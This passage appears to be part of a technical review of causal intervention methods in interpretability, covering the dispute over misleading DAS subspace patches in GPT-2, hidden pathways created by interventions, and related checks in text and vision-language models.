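Makelov and colleagues paired each sentence with one that introduced the names in the opposite order. The correct answer is "Mary" in both, so a restoration score would have no gap to measure. A patch that transfers only the position signal should, however, direct the copying heads to the wrong name. They measured how much of Mary's lead over John the patch removed:

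lead removed = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the model favors "John" on average. The learned directions come from DAS, and the test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that were not in its training data.

| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP, all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
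| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the toy network. Patching along the learned direction removes almost half of the lead, but replacing the entire MLP slightly increases it. Most of the effect disappears without the direction's null-space part, although that part does nothing alone. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part does. After the patch, the MLP's output carries a strong position signal that was barely present before.

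The residual-stream direction keeps about nine tenths of its effect. This comparison is less exact because the residual stream has no true null space: the later layers together respond to every direction. Makelov and colleagues instead used the 192 dimensions that affect the queries of three name-copying heads and treated the rest as the null space. They also computed the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically expected for unrelated directions.

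They recommend running DAS on the residual stream for this reason. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through the residual stream there, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. Signals can bypass a patch to an MLP sublayer, because the residual stream also carries information around it.

#### Would a random MLP do just as well?

The MLP might still hold a real position signal that a single direction can't capture, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 directions. Patching along these removed 62% of the lead, but the figure fell to 17% when the researchers patched the null-space and row-space parts separately. The corresponding figures for the residual stream were 190% and 200%.

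In their most telling experiment, they replaced the MLP's learned weights with random ones. To keep the model working, they kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction that removed even more of the lead than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the patch must work because the MLP sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that use it.

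This suggests that the problem is common. An MLP between two such groups of heads receives the signal as part of its input. Its hidden values usually preserve the difference between the two cases, even within the null space, and another direction in them can write almost anything to the residual stream. DAS only has to combine that direction with one in the null space that carries the difference. Makelov and colleagues support this argument with measurements of GPT-2's layers, but they demonstrated the full effect on only two tasks.

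### The same mechanism can edit a fact

Their second task was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction to make the model give the other landmark's city. Patching along these directions often succeeded, but patching the row-space part alone, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

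These patches closely resemble a method for rewriting facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes an MLP's down-projection W_out by adding a rank-1 matrix, the product of a column vector a and a row vector b. If u stands for the MLP's hidden values, the two methods change its output as follows:

change from a patch = (v · u_source − v · u_target) W_out v

change from a rank-1 edit = (b · u) a

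Makelov and colleagues prove that for any one-direction patch between two prompts, some rank-1 edit has exactly the same effect at the patched token. The patch and the edit both compute one number from the hidden values and add that multiple of a fixed vector to the output.

The toy network has such an edit. The misleading patch raised the output from 1 to 5. Adding 4 to the first output weight changes (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), and an input of 1 then gives 4 · 1 + 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 5 without any patch. The edit produces a new answer by making the output depend on the first value, which played no part in the original answer.

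The converse also holds approximately. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found one-direction interventions that closely matched ROME edits. These interventions were slightly more general than ordinary patches, because v could have any length. The researchers measured success with a score that is 1 when the model becomes certain of the new answer. When they used only the row-space part of v, every score was below 0.001.

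An edit is supposed to change the model, so it is fine for it to use a dormant route. But its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the original fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between where a fact could be restored and where it could be rewritten.

### The reply: no illusion, just geometry

Makelov and colleagues called these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the null-space test, question the strength of the GPT-2 evidence and dispute the idea that a distributed representation can be illusory.

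#### Recalculating the toy example

Their technical argument concerns the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is not perpendicular to the null space of the output weights. It splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part lies in the null space, since 2 · (−0.4) + 1 · 0.8 = 0, and the second lies in the row space. Wu and colleagues patch along the second part from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Its dot product with the source state (5, 0, 5) is 1.0, and with the target state (1, 0, 1) it is 0.2. Multiplying the difference, 0.8, by the vector gives (0, 0.32, 0.16). Adding this to the target state gives (1, 0.32, 1.16), and the output is 0.64 + 1.16 = 1.8.

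The full direction gives 5, so the row-space part keeps only a fifth of the effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test would reject even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of √0.2, or about 0.45. The formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, so the patch moves the state only 0.2 of the required distance, which accounts for the fifth that remained.

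Scaled to length 1, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The source state's value along it is 5/√5 and the target's is 1/√5. Multiplying the difference, 4/√5, by the vector gives (0, 1.6, 0.8). The patched state is therefore (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The row-space part has the full effect, so the faithful direction passes the test.

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales both parts, but say this would make the apparent illusion even larger. The calculation above shows that rescaling both parts makes the illusion disappear. The footnote may rest on their formula for the gap between the two patches, which multiplies the effects of the null-space and row-space parts. With the original lengths, the formula correctly gives 3.2, the gap between 5 and 1.8. With both parts rescaled, it gives 8, twice the effect of the whole patch, but it no longer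 measures the gap because the rescaled parts don't add up to the original direction.

Correcting the arithmetic does not rescue the toy network as a demonstration of the test, however, because the misleading direction passes too.

| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third value | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second values | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

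The network has a single output, so its row space has one dimension. After rescaling, both directions have the same row-space component and must give the same result. The row space of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions, and the 13.5% is informative.

Wu and colleagues' broader point, that overlap with the null space is not enough reason to reject a direction, also holds. A faithful direction can overlap heavily with the null space, as the third value's does. The GPT-2 figures support them. A random direction in the MLP's hidden values would have about three quarters of its squared length in the null space, while the learned direction had only about 42%. The evidence against the learned direction is that it lost its effect without its null-space part and that patching the whole MLP failed.

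#### Does 4.2% count as finding anything?

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction produced the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failed search. Their replication gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues agree with that conclusion, but the two groups dispute whether a researcher using DAS would have been misled.

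A researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy probably wouldn't have been misled. Wu and colleagues argue that the other measure, the share of the correct name's lead that the patch removes, can be high even when the patch changes little. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead but has no practical effect.

The GPT-2 case is far from that example, though. Its average lead was about 3.3 logits, which makes "Mary" about 27 times as probable as "John". Removing 46.7% of such a lead would reduce the ratio to about 6, which is a substantial change for one component at one position, even if it rarely changes the top answer.

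A component can matter even if its interchange accuracy or flip rate is low. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 attention head separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10. Earlier work had identified those two as carriers of the position signal, and they mattered most when the team left out one head at a time. A rule that excluded the MLP because it scored 4.2% would exclude these heads too. Finding components that work together therefore requires a graded measure, but a misleading direction can also look convincing on such a measure.

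The factual experiment raises a different problem, because its patches did change many answers. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return one known answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism is sound, so the high success rates are weak evidence about DAS as its developers intend it to be used. But it does not explain the name-copying result, where the direction worked on new names and templates. Testing on held-out examples guards against overfitting, but it does not rule out a dormant route, because a direction that relies on one can also generalize.

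#### Is the misleading direction really misleading?

The deepest disagreement is over what makes one description of a network better than another. Wu and colleagues note that the toy network's output can be written as x − x + x, with the input copied in more than one way. In suitable coordinates, the supposedly misleading direction carries one of these copies. They see this as a discovery about a distributed representation.

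Makelov and colleagues concede the point for the toy network. If they rotate its hidden coordinates, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the whole signal, while one of the other two new coordinates is disconnected and the other is dormant. The rotated network computes the same function, so which direction counts as real and which as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates.

The direction can also be seen as one of a pair whose effects cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the toy output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Their effects cancel, which is why replacing the first two values separately had no effect. GPT-2's layer-8 MLP might likewise contain two position signals that normally cancel.

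But the choice of coordinates is less arbitrary in a transformer. A rotation that made the MLP direction the main carrier of the signal would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream that bypasses them. Makelov and colleagues argue against such mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. They also think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP along the path.

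The random-weights experiment is the best reason to side with them on GPT-2. If canceling signals appear just as readily in a random MLP, the model did not learn to use them for this task. Wu and colleagues do not discuss that experiment. Their objection does show that calling a result an "illusion" requires a standard of comparison, which may not exist for a small network with no natural division into components.

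One response is to measure how much DAS can achieve through optimization alone. For text-only models, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains a control for every learned direction, using the same sentence pairs with the labels reversed, and repeats each search with five random starts. If the control worked as well as the original, the result would reflect the power of the search more than the model's structure. Random MLP weights provide a similar comparison for directions inside an MLP.

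### Have studies of VLMs run these checks?

The language model inside a VLM also has MLP sublayers with more hidden values than outputs, so the null-space problem should arise there too, although this is an inference from text-only results. No VLM study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the null-space and row-space test to a learned direction.

The clearest use of DAS in VLMs is in Studdiford and Misra's *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026). They studied how two Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, choose between singular and plural verbs. At the last token before the verb, they trained one direction per layer to switch the model's choice. The training and test sentences shared no subjects, intervening nouns or verbs.

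They then taught the models invented words for an imaginary creature, one singular and one plural, by training only the new words' vectors. Some versions learned the difference from sentences, and others only from pictures of one or several creatures. The directions had been learned before these words existed, yet patching along them still shifted the choice of verb. Across four intervention methods, the results did not differ significantly between words learned from pictures and words learned from text.

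This demanding test of generalization makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. But testing generalization did not expose the misleading direction in GPT-2, and Studdiford and Misra report no row-space comparison in their main analysis. Their measure is an average change in log odds, which can rise even when few answers change. The test sentences contained no images, so the experiment tests how a VLM handles grammatical number in text, not how it extracts number from a picture.

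*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) cites Makelov and colleagues and includes more controls. In its task, a VLM is shown two images and must choose which of four marked places in the second matches a marked place in the first. With squiggly shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, while a classifier trained on the model's state at the answer position reached 64%. To test whether the model used the three-dimensional subspace that the classifier relied on, Zhang removed that part of the state or multiplied it by 2 or 4.

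Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than with edits of the same size in 20 random subspaces. The length of the edited states also stayed within its normal range. Other edits at this layer did change answers. Pushing the state toward the output direction of a different letter switched up to 3.8% of answers on this task and up to 18.6% on a task with photographs, compared with at most 0.4% and 1.8% for random directions.

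These controls suit the question Zhang asked. Makelov and colleagues warn about patches that have an effect when they shouldn't, but Zhang's edit had no effect. Zhang also scaled what was already in the state instead of importing a value from another run, and chose the subspace for its readability rather than its effect on the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a readable subspace can be irrelevant to the output at that layer, but it doesn't test whether DAS would find a misleading subspace.

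Most other interventions in VLMs don't use learned directions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how models track which object is where. It swaps the entire states of the visual tokens covering either the colored squares alone or the squares and the strips of background around them. Including the strips switched the model's answer to the other color, which suggests that information about the objects' order is also spread over the background. The experiment did not optimize a direction, so its result cannot come from the mixture that DAS can find. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) gives several kinds of evidence for related position-based indices, which some attention heads compute and others use to retrieve an object's features.

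*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a direction instead of swapping one. The direction for each object is the average difference between the visual tokens' states when a preceding prompt refers to that object and when it does not. This average contains only changes that occur on ordinary inputs, so it is less likely than a DAS direction to depend on a dormant direction. That protection weakens if the researcher scales the difference far beyond its normal size.

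Huang and Wang came closer to the disputed method in their flag experiments, where they swapped only part of a state, but they took their directions from a lens rather than from training on the desired answer. Researchers have also used direction patching to study spatial relations. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites work that locates the effect of spatial directions in the middle and deep layers of several VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

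Checking a learned direction in a VLM would take little extra work. Suppose DAS found a direction inside one MLP that made the model report a strawberry's usual color instead of the visible one. The researcher could replace all of that MLP's hidden values with those from the source run, then patch only the row-space part of the direction at length 1, which can be computed from the down-projection matrix alone. If both patches failed, repeating the search in the same MLP with random weights would show whether the MLP's position in the network was enough to explain the original success.

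## When an intervention puts the model in a state it never reaches

The misleading direction in the toy network worked by raising a hidden value from 0, where ordinary inputs always leave it, to 2. Researchers can also create such states without subspace patching, by adding noise, setting a head's output to zero or combining parts of two runs. Later layers may then receive an input that they never get in normal use, and the output may reveal little about how the model usually reaches its answer.

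*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how easily a patch can produce a state the model never reaches. Suppose the model's natural states for one class fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk. The same happens for some pair of natural states in any convex shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

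They also tested three common interventions in Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. They compared sets of states using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. All three interventions produced states that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

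### Harmless and harmful departures

For many claims, an unnatural state is harmless if the unusual part of it doesn't affect later computation. For example, changes in the null space of an MLP's down-projection don't change its output. The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which is Grant and colleagues' term for units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention.

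Their example is a small network that receives four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and has three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network adds the three units and outputs class A if the total is positive. The average difference between the natural A and B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show each B state with this difference added.

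| State | (a, b, c, d) | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the intended answer, A. But the whole score for the first B state comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states.

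Moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states removes its effect. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural part of the state. But the second patched state also loses its effect, even though it relied on unit 1, as a natural A state can. Both patched states move to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0, so the average of the two natural A states is not an A state for this network. A patch can therefore fail the projection test without using a hidden pathway.

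A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the first patched state gives A when a separate context signal is low. When the signal is somewhat higher, it gives a third answer, C, which no ordinary run would produce at that level. An experiment that used only prompts with a low context signal would miss this side effect.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

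To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. If a patch should produce a state that represents a blue strawberry, they average natural states that represent one. The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from that average or points in a different direction.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS, and the resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

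The penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not rule it out, as the researchers acknowledge. It also treats harmless and harmful departures from natural states alike. The small network suggests another weakness. The training target is an average of natural states, and such an average can itself be unnatural.

### Planting pathways to test the warning signs

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026) got around this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways themselves. They used four text-only models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two tasks, choosing a singular or plural verb and choosing "he" or "she".

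Each planted unit reads the input x to an MLP sublayer at the last token, a few layers after the patch:

unit's output = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. If that largest value is 3.0 and b is 3.1, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. A patch that raises u · x to 4.1 makes the unit output 1, which changes the scores of the possible answers. Each setup had 24 such units.

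For every intervention, Liu and Chen compared the model's output when the planted pathways were on and when they were off. A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. Their 1,405,500 interventions, run in 928 setups, included whole-state patches, average differences and DAS.

#### Distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious precaution is to distrust patched states that lie far from natural ones. The researchers tested this idea with AUROC (the AUC used for VELens). Here, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success has a higher warning score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that genuine successes tend to get the higher warning scores.

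On the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural state had an AUROC of 0.21–0.46 across the four models. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen say this is probably because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the normal mechanism often requires a larger change.

The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026) already checks patched states in reward models, which are text models that score answers instead of writing them. It flags a patched state whose Mahalanobis distance from natural states is greater than 2. This distance accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. The library then labels the departure harmless if the patch's effect is under 10% of the original score difference, and pernicious otherwise.

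Both rules look unreliable as described. The models Nadaf tested have 4,096-dimensional states. If natural states were normally distributed, a typical one would have a Mahalanobis distance of about √4096, or 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the code rescales the distance. The 10% rule would label a patch pernicious even if its large effect came through the model's normal mechanism. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

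### Clamping what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at the layers after the patch instead. Their test works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron at the last token in the layers after the patched one, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Apply the intervention, and note the answer and its lead over the rival answer.
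3. Apply it again, but force each of those neurons to stay within the range recorded for that answer. Later layers respond to the clamped values.
4. Divide the loss in the answer's lead by the model's typical lead on ordinary prompts.

Suppose a patch gives "she" a lead of 3 logits, but "she" trails by 1 after clamping, a drop of 4. If the typical lead is also 4, the score is 1, which means unusual neuron values contributed as much as a typical lead. The method counts negative scores as zero.

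Three types of planted pathway push individual neurons outside their natural range. The first uses new silent units, the second uses one existing neuron, and the third uses 64 existing neurons. A fourth, "in-range" type spreads its influence over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. The table shows the range of AUROC values for wrong-mechanism successes across the four models.

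| Warning score | "He"/"she", visible pathways | "He"/"she", in-range | Verbs, visible pathways | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

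Clamping's AUROC of 0.82–1.00 on visible pathways is partly a result of the design. Clamping forces the new silent units' output back to zero, which is almost the same operation that defined a wrong-mechanism success. The scores can also be unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 setup on different hardware lowered clamping's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

The in-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 on them in the three larger models. The version in the last row first moves each layer's activity toward the pattern of the 30 most similar natural runs. This helped in the Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, but the score was still 0.48 on "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

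The test would need some adaptation for VLMs, since it covers only MLP neurons at the last token. A patch to visual tokens could activate a pathway at other positions or through attention, and the test would miss it. The test also needs enough natural runs with the same answer, so testing "blue" would require many pictures for which "blue" is correct.

### Optimized directions find the shortcut

The planted pathways also test the worry about DAS under controlled conditions. When DAS was trained on models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task. On the verb task, that share of successes ranged from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

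Scaling the patches by up to four times allowed even directions trained before the planting to activate the pathways. In the same "he" or "she" setups, 31–77% of these directions' successes came mainly from a planted pathway. Strong steering can therefore be misleading even if the direction came from an unmodified model.

These figures do not estimate how common hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen made theirs powerful enough that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3. The experiment shows that DAS will often use such a shortcut if one exists, and that high interchange accuracy cannot be used to tell whether it has.

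The researchers also tried penalizing unusual activity in later layers during DAS training. On "he" and "she" in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on visible pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite the penalty.

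### What turned up in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, treating a score above 1 as a sign of unusual activity. For any model and task, at most 0.8% of the successful whole-state, average-difference and DAS patches scored above 1.

They also searched for alternative routes, excluding the direction DAS had found and the main direction in which natural states vary. In Pythia-6.9B, this search still produced 2,232 successful patches, none of which exceeded the threshold. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they excluded. That fits Wu and colleagues' view that a representation can be widely distributed without being an illusion.

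In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on "he" and "she" exceeded the threshold with the same restricted search. All of these patches were at the last token after layer 20 of 28, and they pushed neurons that are active on ordinary prompts beyond their usual range. Whole-state patches at the same place produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

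These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because later layers can react to the clamping itself, which may make the original answer look more dependent on unusual activity than it was. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The GPT-2 and Pythia results, including the clean ones, therefore provide almost no evidence about in-range pathways.

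### Maps that can fit any explanation

DAS is at least restricted to linear directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. The method uses this network to transform a state into new coordinates, swaps some of them with those from the source run, and transforms the result back.

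They prove that with an unrestricted map of this kind, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital pictures.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.

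This is possible partly because every input has its own state, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify both inputs, as a lookup table would. Swapping their coordinates can create a combination that matches no natural state, and the map can send that combination to whatever state produces the required answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name-copying task with text-only Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

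High accuracy with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a model implements the proposed algorithm. Restricting the map to linear directions makes the test stricter, but assumes that the model represents the variable linearly. The result can still be unfaithful, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

A patch can mislead even if every value it inserts comes from a real run. Copying one head's output into another run pairs it with a state of the rest of the model that may never naturally occur with it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects patching in text-only models.

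An invented model shows the effect. Its logit difference, "blue" minus "red", is the product of one head's output and the rest of the model's output. Both are 3 for a blue strawberry and 1 for a red one, so the logit differences are 9 and 1. Copying the head's output from the blue run into the red run raises the difference from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. Copying it in the other direction lowers the difference from 9 to 3, an effect of 6. The interaction is the gap between the two effects:

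interaction = effect of damaging the blue run − effect of restoring the red run = 6 − 2 = 4

If both blue values were 2 instead of 3, the two effects would be 2 and 1, and the interaction would be only 1. Halving the distance between the runs cuts the interaction to a quarter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general limit of the same form:

size of interaction ≤ change in the component × change in the rest of the model × maximum curvature

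Curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear. If that computation is linear between the two runs, the interaction is zero at any distance.

The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads look important. For GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked every attention head by the effect of restoring it and again by the effect of damaging it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name-copying task, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the two names and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with new ones. With new names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

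One head in GPT-2 small had the largest restoring effect, 2.575 logits, but its damaging effect was only 0.294 logits, the 12th largest. Replacing the outputs of 26 heads in a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but push toward the wrong name when it is damaged.

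Using very similar prompts reduces interactions, but it can hide relevant components. When the prompts differed only by swapping the two names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by damaging score, even though those heads help detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the rest of the run.

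### Noise and zeros in vision-language models

The best direct evidence for VLMs is Golovanevsky and colleagues' comparison of noise with realistic image pairs. It shows that the choice between them affects the result, but not that noise activates hidden pathways. The closest evidence that noise disrupts a mechanism comes from Zhang and Nanda's work on the copying heads in GPT-2, a text-only model.

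VLM experiments add enough noise to make a similar disruption plausible. Liu, Zhong and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the visual tokens. If the noise is independent of the tokens, their variance becomes 1 + 9 = 10 times its normal size. Across the whole picture, a typical noisy token is then about 3.2 times as far from the average token as usual. Normalization can correct the length of such a vector but not its direction. Salazar and colleagues instead used a picture of noise, which passes through the image encoder, so the language model receives tokens that some picture can produce.

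Zero ablation is also out of distribution by construction, according to Nadaf, because a component that normally varies around some other value may never output zero. Lietzow and colleagues zeroed attention heads in five VLMs, which changed most usual-color answers but few visible-color ones. General damage to the model would probably have affected both, so the result is reassuring, but the zeros themselves could still have pushed the model toward the visible color. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages would be a useful comparison.

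The evidence for hidden pathways and for interactions that grow with distance comes from text-only models. Both problems probably extend to VLMs, because their language models have the same kinds of components. Interactions may be larger when switching between two unrelated pictures changes hundreds of visual tokens at once, but this is inferred from the mathematical limit rather than measured.

### Moving states between layers

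*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) tests a different intervention in VLMs, overwriting the states in the last few layers with states saved from early layers of the same run. Each late layer then receives a state that the model produced, but at a depth where it would not normally occur.

Shanbhag and colleagues asked the 28-layer Qwen2-VL-2B how many objects were in a picture. Moving text states from layers 2–4 into the last three layers lowered the correct answer's logit from 15.79 to 2.03. Moving visual states from the same layers raised it slightly, from 15.78 to 16.42. They conclude that text tokens need processing throughout the network, while visual tokens hardly change and can skip the intermediate layers.

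The collapse was almost inevitable if the text states included the answer position, as they did in the matching PaliGemma experiment. Overwriting that position's final state with one from layer 4 amounts to applying the logit lens at layer 4, which is usually too early for a meaningful reading. The small effect of moving visual states is also unsurprising, because only the last few layers could still use them. The visual states could have changed completely and been useful in the middle of the network without affecting this test.

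Other results conflict with the idea that visual tokens stay essentially the same. Nikankin and colleagues improved VLMs' answers by copying later visual states into earlier layers, which should have made little difference if the states were interchangeable. When Shanbhag and colleagues moved text states from layers 18–22 into the last layers of PaliGemma2-10B, the correct answer's logit fell only from 12.84 to 12.63, which does not fit their claim that text needs the full depth of the network.

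The published losses for Qwen2-VL raise a further doubt. The loss was about 19.6 before any patch, while uniform guessing over roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries would give about 12. Moving the text states lowered the loss to between 10 and 12, even though the correct answer's logit fell sharply. The loss and the logit may therefore have been computed for different target words. The paper also describes the visual patch inconsistently, placing it in the image encoder in one passage and among the language model's visual tokens in another.

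A second experiment replaced selected visual tokens with the most similar text tokens before the first layer, and those positions then received more attention. Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the increase to text needing more processing, because they take the replacement to have preserved the meaning. But they also cite evidence that visual tokens start out nearly perpendicular to text embeddings, so even the most similar text token may be a poor match. The model may have given these positions more attention simply because it never normally receives a lone text token among visual tokens.

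## Why a located component may not be the place to intervene

Even when an intervention keeps every state within its normal range, its score can be misleading because other components may compensate for the change. A component that contributes a lot in ordinary runs can then look unimportant, and editing it may barely affect the answer.

### Two components, one job

Suppose two heads, A and B, both detect that a strawberry is blue. A sends a signal of 10 and B a signal of 7, and later layers add only the stronger signal to the logit difference ("blue" minus "red"). The rest of the model contributes −2. In the damaged run, noise on the picture silences both heads.

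| Run | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +8 | – |
| Intact, A removed | +5 | −3 |
| Intact, B removed | +8 | 0 |
| Intact, both removed | −2 | −10 |
| Damaged | −2 | – |
| Damaged, A restored | +8 | +10 |
| Damaged, B restored | +5 | +7 |
| Damaged, both restored | +8 | +10 |

Together, the heads contribute 10 points. The effects of removing each one alone add up to 3 points, while the effects of restoring each one alone add up to 17, because restoring counts their shared contribution twice. A researcher who ranked components by single removals would discard B, and one who switched off only A to stop the model from answering "blue" would fail.

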